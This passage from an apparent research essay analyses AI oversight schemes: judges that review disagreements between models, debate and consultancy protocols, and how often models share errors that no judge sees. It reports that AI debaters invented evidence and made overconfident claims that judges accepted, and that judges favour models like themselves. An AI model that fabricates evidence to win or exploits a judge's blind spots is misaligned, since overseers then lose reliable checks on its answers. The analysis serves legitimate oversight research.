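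In the FDA's example, 220 people take both tests, and the results differ for nine of them. A perfect third test shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine. Both tests were wrong for seven of the other 211 people, so the new test made eight errors and the old one fifteen. Only one of the new test's eight errors was among the disagreements, so coverage was one eighth. Someone who assumed that the tests were right whenever they agreed would conclude that the new test made one error in 220.

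Some researchers also use the third test to correct the old test's results, then report how often the new test agrees with the corrected results. In the example, this raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that flipping a coin instead of using the third test would also raise agreement, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from the disagreements alone, even when the third test is perfect. It says the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more. Among these 220 people, the old test made seven more errors than the new one, however many errors they shared. But the ratio of their errors depends on the number shared. The old test would have made eight times as many errors as the new one if they had shared none, but it made only about twice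 as many because they shared seven.

Checking some of the agreed cases helps, but it matters which ones. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) considers studies that check everyone who tests positive on either of two tests, including people who test positive on both. Such a study can compare how often the two tests detect a disease, but it can't establish the detection rate of either test.

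With the FDA's figures, a study that checked only people who tested positive on at least one test would find 45 with the disease, of whom the new test detected 44 and the old one 40. The new test detects 1.1 times as many cases as the old one. It appears to detect 98% of all cases, but both tests missed another six people, so its true detection rate is 44 out of 51, or 86%. An AI judge that reviewed only the claims accepted by at least one model would likewise miss any true claims that both models rejected, and so would overestimate the share of true claims that each model accepts.

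### What an even split means

In Priest and Klein's model, the plaintiff win rate approaches 50% because the disputes that go to trial lie close to the decision standard. By contrast, when a perfect judge decides yes-or-no questions between two AI models, each model wins half of the contested cases if and only if their error rates are equal. Those rates could both be 1% or both be 40%, and the questions could be easy or hard. For example, two models that make occasional random slips in simple arithmetic, equally often, would split the verdicts evenly even though none of the cases was close.

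The split also changes differently as contested cases become rarer. If D is the difference between the two error rates and d is the disagreement rate, the better model's share of the verdicts is:

1/2 + D/(2d)

With D at 5 percentage points, that share rises from 68% to 78% to 100% as the disagreement rate falls from 14% to 9% to 5%. Unless the models are equally accurate or the difference between them shrinks too, the share moves away from 50% as disagreements become rarer, whereas in Priest and Klein's model the win rate moves towards 50% as trials become rarer.

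The contrast arises because, as Gelbach pointed out, Priest and Klein assumed that both sides were equally accurate, whereas one AI model can be more accurate than the other. An operator needs separate evidence to find out whether the contested questions are harder than the rest, such as forecasts like those Lera and colleagues used to sort lawsuits by difficulty.

### When both sides are wrong

If a question has more than two possible answers, two models can disagree and both be wrong. Let m be the share of questions on which they give different wrong answers, while s remains the share on which they give the same wrong answer. The disagreement rate becomes:

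e1 + e2 − 2s − m

Suppose again that the error rates are 10% and 5% and that both models are wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. The table shows how the record depends on whether their wrong answers match.

| Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Contested cases | Coverage | Wrong answers left if the judge must pick one | Wrong answers left if the judge can reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
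| 30 | 0 | 90 | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | 105 | 70% | 30 | 15 |
| 0 | 30 | 120 | 100% | 30 | 0 |

High coverage no longer means that the judge can correct the errors. In the last row, every error by the better model reaches the judge, but the judge cannot correct 30 of them because no model gave the right answer. The limit that Chen describes depends on how often all the models are wrong, whether or not their answers match.

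Forcing the judge to choose also distorts the comparison between the models. In the last row, one model is right in 70 contested cases, the other is right in 20, and both are wrong in the remaining 30. Depending on how the judge decides those 30, the count could range from 100–20 to 70–50, and the apparent difference in error rates from 8 to 2 percentage points. If the judge can reject both answers, the record gives the true difference and m, but not s, because matching wrong answers still never reach the judge.

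Agreement between two models should be better evidence that their answer is correct when there are more answers to choose from. If both pick a wrong answer at random, they pick the same one a third of the time with four options, but only about once in 1,000 times with 1,000 options.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined questions of both kinds, though it measured how consistently one model gave the same answer across 50 attempts. The correlation between consistency and correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on mathematics problems with 1,000 possible answers, and from 0.20 to 0.38 on four-option science questions. The number of options may not explain the whole gap, because the subjects also differ. Ding also found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

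When Chen asked the models four-option science questions without showing the options, they all failed together more often, on 12.7% of the questions, probably because they could no longer get the right answer by a lucky guess. An operator who switches to open questions may therefore have more reason to trust matching answers, but will also send the judge more cases in which neither answer is right.

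## Judging the judge on contested cases

The calculations so far assumed a judge that is always right. Real judges make mistakes, and operators often estimate how many from the judge's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. That score can be much too high, because the questions that reach the judge are a different mix from those in the benchmark.

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of close calls. The judge would score 91.5% on a benchmark where a tenth of the questions are close calls, but only 70.5% on a set of contested cases where seven tenths are.

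The ranking of judge models depends on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models on three benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a judge's accuracy also state which subset of cases it judged.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) scores AI judges separately on contested items, though it sorts the items by disagreement among people, not models. One of its three datasets has six volunteers' ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. The volunteers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, differed by at least two points on nearly half of the messages. A single score for all 400 doesn't show how well a judge does on that half.

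On some contested items, the AI judges seemed to do better than people. To find out why, He et al. set one human rater aside, used the others to pick out the contested items, and then scored the rater they had set aside as if that person were the judge. On summaries of code, this rater showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. If researchers choose items because certain raters disagree on them, those raters are bound to agree poorly on those items, so anyone who took no part in the selection looks good by comparison.

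The same thing happens with two models. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on such questions add up to 100% and average 50%, however good both models are overall. A judge that is right on 60% of these questions beats that average but may still do worse than the better model.

### The break-even rule

Without a judge, the operator could use the better model's answer every time. A judge is worth having only if it does better than that.

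Let a be the judge's accuracy on contested cases and d the disagreement rate. The shared errors remain whatever the judge does, and the judge's own mistakes add to them, so the final error rate is:

s + (1 − a)d

The better model alone has an error rate of e2, which consists of the shared errors, s, and the errors that only it makes, e2 − s. The judge therefore helps only if (1 − a)d is less than e2 − s. Since d is the sum of e1 − s and e2 − s, this is the same as:

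a > (e1 − s)/d

The right side is the share of contested cases on which the better model is correct. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5% and a shared error of 3%, the better model was correct on 70 of the 90 contested cases, or 78%.

| Judge's accuracy on contested cases | Wrong verdicts out of 90 | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 6.6% |
| 70.5% | 27 | 5.7% |
| 78% | 20 | 5.0% |
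| 80% | 18 | 4.8% |
| 91.5% | 8 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 3.0% |

A judge that is right 80% of the time reduces the final error rate only from 5% to 4.8%, and it takes 90 rulings to remove two errors. An operator who relies on the benchmark score of 91.5% would expect the error rate to fall to 3.8%. But if the judge is actually right on only 70.5% of contested cases, the error rate rises to 5.7%, which is worse than having no judge.

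The bar also depends on how often the models make the same errors. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong in 0.5% of cases, the bar would be 68%, and the same 80% accurate judge would reduce the error rate to 3.3%. If both were wrong in 5% of cases, the better model would be right in every contested case and no judge could help.

An operator can't work out the bar from the judge's verdicts. If the 80% judge is equally accurate whichever model is right, it rules for the better model in 56 of the 70 cases where that model is right and in 4 of the 20 where that model is wrong. The better model therefore wins 60 of the 90 cases, or 67%, although it was right in 78% of them.

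It is easier to check only the verdicts that go against the better model, because the judge changes nothing when it rules for that model. On yes-or-no questions, the judge helps if more than half of these reversals are correct. In the example, 16 of the 30 reversals are correct and 14 are not, which gives the gain of two.

Recchia and colleagues apply a similar standard to human oversight, asking whether it beats deferring to the model. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read an argument from the model for each option reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

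The rule counts all errors equally, which may be a mistake if the operator distrusts the better model. A model that is right 95% of the time could still make its few errors where they do the most harm. A trustworthy judge that did not meet the rule's threshold might then be worth keeping, because the errors it prevents could matter more than the ones it adds.

### Close calls and lapses

A judge that is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of close calls passes the 78% bar only if fewer than half of the contested cases are close calls. The rest would have to be lapses, in which one model makes a mistake on an easy question.

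There is some evidence that the share of contested cases that are close calls grows as models improve. *AICCE* (2026) describes a compliance-checking system in which models debate when they disagree. Weaker models triggered more debates and gained more from them. The paper concludes that for stronger models, debate mainly settled the remaining ambiguous cases. If so, the same judge could become less accurate on contested cases as the models it judges improve. But the paper's conclusion rests partly on how little debate improved the stronger models' accuracy, and accuracy would also barely change if the debates were settling clear cases badly.

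In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, weak judges working without help answered only 23% to 26% of contested questions correctly, about as many as they would by guessing. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Because the whole set is difficult, this result does not show that contested questions are harder than the others. An operator could test that by also giving the judge some agreed cases and comparing its accuracy on the two groups.

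A lapse can also leave the judge with a hard case. If a strong model slips on an expert question, another expert may see the mistake at once, but a judge without that expertise may have to guess, as it would on a close call.

### Debates over natural disagreements

The disagreements in the study by Jiang and colleagues arose naturally. The study used two small models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, with two pairs of debaters and three sets of questions, for a total of 12 combinations. The table compares the judges' accuracy with that of the better model in each pair.

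| Method | Average accuracy | Combinations in which it beat the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 64.6% | – |
| Models discuss and may concede | 62.1% | 5 of 12 |
| Each model argues separately | 57.0% | 2 of 12 |
| Models debate and may not concede | 49.2% | 2 of 12 |
| Judge alone | 19.6% | 0 of 12 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that discussion did 12.9 percentage points better than debate, but by the break-even rule neither was good enough on average. Debate did no better than flipping a coin between the two answers. On the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right in only 33% to 44% of debates. Discussion beat the better model in all four combinations that used GPQA but in only one of the other eight.

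Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, obtained a better result. They gave four small models questions about images and started a debate only when two of them disagreed, with each defending its own answer. The judge could not see the image and relied on the models' descriptions and arguments. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL, was right on 55.0% of the questions on which it disagreed with another model. After a debate, the judge was right on 60.5% of them, 5.5 points more than Qwen2.5-VL.

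Most of this gain was possible without a debate. In consultancy, where a single model explained its answer and the judge questioned it, the judge was right 59.9% of the time. Results also got worse when one model was much more accurate than the other, as expected from the break-even rule. The biggest improvement, from 30.7% to 59.3%, was over the weakest model, but an operator who knew how the models compared would not have relied on that model.

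In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic also chose its own side. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

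In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's claims without checking them. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.

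Even in the successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. An operator who followed the critic would have done about as well, so whether those pairs need a judge depends on whether the operator can trust the critic.

### Debates with assigned sides

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared competitive and collaborative debate on the same task, which was to decide whether answers written by GPT-4 contained an error. In the competitive version, the experimenters assigned the models opposite sides on every answer. In the collaborative version, the models debated only if their first verdicts differed, and each had to acknowledge the other's valid points. One of the two debaters also served as the judge.

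The study used F2, a score out of 100 that rewards finding errors and, to a lesser extent, avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82 alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74. When the two models debated competitively, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the score fell to 25. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge accepted them.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a result from game theory. If each debater cares only about winning, both may say whatever best supports their assigned side, true or not. Their statements then carry no information, and a perfectly rational judge would ignore them and do as well as before. Competition alone therefore does not guarantee improvement. Real judges can do worse because they don't ignore the statements.

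The competitive version's second disadvantage is that it reopens questions on which the models already agree. In the example with 1,000 questions, both models are right on 880 and wrong on 30. A judge that reviewed all 910 and made mistakes on only 5% of the 880 would add 44 errors, more than the 30 it could remove. When Chen and colleagues skipped the competitive debate wherever the models' first verdicts matched, scores improved but stayed below those of the collaborative version.

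*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports a similar effect on a different task, classifying how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, because the first answer was usually right and the debate gave the judge a plausible reason to doubt it. Debate helped when the system used it only for the 14% of cases in which the model in charge was least certain.

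The collaborative version beat the better model when the two were evenly matched. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, it gained 2.6 or 2.1 points, depending on which model was the judge. With the much weaker Mistral Small as its partner, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4, compared with 81.0 alone. Llama still gained 2.5 points with the same partner, so a large difference in ability does not always cancel the benefit.

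Carro and colleagues also assigned sides, but they tested whether a debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, each made three statements of up to 100 words about subjects such as mirror life. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 people. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

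AI judges knew much more about these subjects, and debate helped them less.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Every AI judge except Gemma was far more accurate before the debate than the people were after it, so on these questions people would have done better to ask one of those models than to judge a debate. But debate is meant for questions that no available model can answer reliably, and asking a model would not help with those.

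### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether a judge can learn anything from how confident the debaters are. They ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. They assigned the sides, and each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches.

The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning a debate should add up to about 100%. The models gave themselves an average chance of 72.9% after their first speech and 83.3% after their last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%. Models that debated copies of themselves, and knew that their opponent was equally capable, still went from 64.1% to 75.2%. When models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average estimate began at 50.0% but rose to 57.1%.

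Parties this optimistic would nearly always go to trial under the Landes–Posner–Gould condition. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 83%, the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance exceeds the defendant's by about 66 percentage points, twice the threshold that Priest and Klein used. In their model the parties' errors are random, so a gap that large usually means the case is close. The AI models' errors consistently favoured their own side, so both could refuse to concede even in a clear case. However, policy questions have no answer key, and AI models may be less overconfident about questions of fact.

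Confidence was no better a guide when Jiang and colleagues had models discuss questions with known answers and report high, medium or low confidence. The calibration scores for one model, GLM-4.6, imply that it reported high confidence more than 90% of the time, both when its final answer was right and when it was wrong.

The judge's own confidence may be more useful. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgments.

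An operator could therefore follow the judge when it is confident and otherwise use the better model's answer. In the earlier example, seven tenths of the 90 contested cases are close calls. If the better model were right on 78% of both the close calls and the easy cases, and the judge recognised every close call and left it to that model, the final error rate would be 4.5%, compared with 5.7% if the judge decided everything. A judge that was often confident but wrong would reduce or eliminate that gain, so the operator would have to check how well its confidence matches its accuracy on contested cases.

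## Measuring the errors that models share

Even a judge that makes no mistakes leaves every shared error uncorrected. The worked examples so far mostly assumed that two models share errors on 3% of questions, but the rate for real pairs can be much lower or much higher. Several studies have measured how often models fail together, but they use different metrics, and a pair of models can look very similar on one and quite different on another.

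### How often wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers on two public leaderboards. The Helm leaderboard covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

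When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In the earlier notation, this rate is s/(s + m), the share of joint failures that a disagreement filter hides from the judge. At 60%, the judge sees only the other 40% of the questions that both models get wrong, and neither answer to those is right.

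On the Hugging Face questions, wrong answers matched about 7 percentage points more often when the models came from the same company, and about 8 points more often when they shared a base architecture. On Helm, wrong answers from two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than those from two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2 points.

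Much of the variation remains unexplained. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. An operator who paired these two for variety would get almost none.

Two models can match more often when both are wrong and still share fewer errors overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same answer on half of those, so they share errors on 10% of all questions. Two stronger models are both wrong on only 5% but give the same answer on 80% of those, so they share errors on 4%. However, disagreement exposes only a fifth of the questions that both stronger models get wrong, compared with half for the weaker pair.

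More recent models also often give the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models erred, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the shared errors may come from the questions, since exam writers often include one especially tempting wrong option.

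### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. To compare models of different accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is:

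κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, a1 and a2, which spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. With n options per question, it is:

a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)/(n − 1)

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would be expected to give the same answer 65% of the time. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. κ is 0 when the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 when they always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

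Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models were more alike. Models were only slightly more alike on hard questions than on easy ones, so the trend is unlikely to come from difficulty alone. The trend was stronger among models that had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

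Similarity also affects how models judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family. A judge that resembles one of the two models in a dispute may therefore side with it too often, which is a reason to choose a judge unlike either.

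### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding models helps less than one would expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority label from 100 people as correct.

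Kohli summarised the overlap as an effective number of votes. If k judges' errors each have variance v and every pair has error correlation φ, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable on average:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges would be worth almost as much, at 1.95, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

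All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. A scheme that called in a judge only when the models disagreed would miss all 29. The other 22 of the 51 would reach the judge, but none of the models had given the right label.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

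People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimated that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew labels at random for each item, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items.

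The effective number, like any figure based on pairs of models, does not show how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on five.

The 5.2% figure may be too high. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, whereas in *LLMs as a Jury* the consensus of four models was right on 95.6% of MATH-500 problems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4%. If Chen's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, those problems would look like failures by every model.

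A mistake in the answer key can also make models appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors correlated at about 0.37 to 0.60 when they estimated quantities. It lists faulty keys as a possible cause, along with similar training text and question design. Researchers measuring shared error should therefore recheck the key on the questions that every model misses.

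### Shared error on false claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared error directly, counting only false claims. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets and ranged from short facts, such as which country a city is in, to statements about whether a film review is positive. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

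They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. The first used the model's output, the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The second used a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims in their outputs, partly because they tended to answer "Yes" to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this tendency, the figure fell to 13.3%. For probes, it was 9.1%.

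| | Outputs, adjusted | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Shared error | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 compared with 0.25).

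On average, the second model exposed only about two fifths of the better model's errors (coverage was 0.39 with one type of probe and 0.43 with another). But shared error varied widely between pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

### A contradiction check

Operators usually have no answer key for real work, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two statements separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if the operator doesn't know which. If two models accept both statements, they share that error.

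Suppose two models each judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement. The check then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. These answers are wrong but consistent, since each model accepts one statement and rejects the other, just as it would if it answered correctly. A consistency check therefore cannot detect the error.

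After the adjustment for answering "Yes" too often, the check caught 30% to 78% of the outputs' shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes it caught 5% to 77%. The 5% came from questions about short passages, where both were consistently wrong in 73% of the probes' shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues trained those probes on both statements of each pair, which pushed them towards consistent answers. When they trained the same type of probe on only one statement of each pair, the check caught 20% instead of 5%. Training a model to be consistent can therefore hide its errors without correcting them, so a clean result is weak evidence of accuracy in models that rarely contradict themselves.

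The guarantee also requires that exactly one statement in each pair be true. That is easy to ensure for two numbers but harder for a long legal argument, where a badly written opposite might also be true. Two models that rightly accepted both statements would then seem to share an error.

### Ranking the agreed claims

The contradiction check gives a minimum for shared error, but an operator also needs to know which agreed claims to review. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to take the claims that both models accept and rank them by how likely they are to be false. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

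The detector scored 0.82 with one type of probe and 0.73 with the other on data from the dataset it was trained on. It scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it was not trained on. For short factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of the ranking found 78% of the shared errors when the detector had been trained on such statements, but 38% when it had been trained on the other four datasets. For some pairs of models, the ranking was much worse than random on datasets outside the training data, with scores as low as 0.11.

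A simpler ranking did better on average than a detector trained elsewhere. It orders agreed claims by the confidence of the less confident of the two probes, lowest first. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it scored 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other. With the first type, 23% of the claims in the top tenth of the ranking were shared errors, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

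A detector of shared errors that used only one model's activations did as well as one that used both. Probes trained to separate true claims from false ones did better still, scoring 0.90. Shared errors therefore do not seem to leave a trace that appears only when two models are compared, and reading either model's activations more accurately is a better way to find them.

### Two kinds of judge with the same errors

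*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether models built in different ways make different mistakes. It compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. Each judge scored pieces of work against a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for a total of 5,003 verdicts that could be compared with human ratings.

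Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 84 most confident rating-scale errors, 12 from each of seven datasets. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on them and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242, or 96.0%. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with 47.9% expected under independence.

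This limits what a second judge can add. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. No cascade with these three language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. When Jev was the cheap judge, this was mainly because its confident verdicts were seldom right where the language model would have been wrong.

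Not all of these errors are clear mistakes. Where several people had rated the same work, they disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Jev and the language models also gave lower ratings than people did on most of the datasets, possibly because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Whether or not an error is a clear mistake, agreement among the judges hides from an operator that their ratings differ from what people wanted.

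Shared training data may explain part of the similarity. The Decider's published training code uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the training examples.

### Different models or better ones

Operators often choose models from different companies, hoping that their errors will differ. In the four studies below, errors are only slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family.

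| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Despite the lower correlation, Gorbett and colleagues found almost no reduction in shared error. With the first type of probe, it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the second, it was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Part of the reason was that two of the five families had only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the figures stayed at 9.8% and 8.9% for the first type of probe and were 8.4% for both groups with the second.

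A model's developer is also a poor guide to which pairs will differ. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, while most of the other models averaged 0.90. The two studies used different models and scored them differently, so the same pair of companies can be a good choice for one kind of work and a bad one for another.

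Adding a second model lowers error correlation more than choosing that model from a different company does. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Asking one model repeatedly is a weak check. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

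Accuracy usually matters more than variety when models are unequal. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points worse than the group's best member on hard questions, because the weaker models outvoted the stronger one. Variety helped among models of similar accuracy, where a mixed group scored about 2.7 points higher than repeated attempts by the best model.

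The same trade-off affects shared errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the least correlated pair of models shared errors on 4.9% of false claims in the short factual statements, while the best pair shared errors on 0.6%. The least correlated models were also weak, so they made more errors that could overlap.

The earlier formula for s shows when each approach is worthwhile. If both models have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, coverage simplifies to (1 − e)(1 − ρ).

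| Error rate of each model | Error correlation | Shared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 17% | 0.36 | 8.0% | 53% |
| 2% | 0.36 | 0.75% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.55% | 73% |

At a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about as many shared errors as making both models 3 points more accurate. At a 2% error rate, independent errors would almost never coincide, so nearly all shared errors come from correlation. The same reduction in correlation then removes more than a quarter of them. The finding that variety among models hardly helps therefore applies mainly to models that make many mistakes. For very accurate models, a less correlated partner helps more, if it is nearly as accurate.

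### Do the results hold for the strongest models?

Gorbett and colleagues tested only open-weight models and had them answer without reasoning first, even though six of the 15 can reason. Stronger models that reason will accept far fewer false claims of the same difficulty, so the shared error of about 9% should not apply to them.

The correlation probably carries over to stronger models. The 15 models in Chen's family comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average correlation of 0.46 on mixed questions and 0.38 on harder ones, higher than the 0.28 for the open-weight models' probes. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, their correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a more expensive model from each vendor, and these models repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. However, Rao and Callison-Burch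 did not test any vendor's flagship model, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in Chen's study.

If two equally accurate models rarely err and their errors have a correlation between 0.38 and 0.46, each is right on roughly 55% to 60% of the questions that the other gets wrong. That is more than the two fifths that Gorbett and colleagues measured, but both models still get the remaining 40% to 45% or so wrong. The share that the other model gets right could be lower for the best models, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that wrong answers become more alike as accuracy rises.

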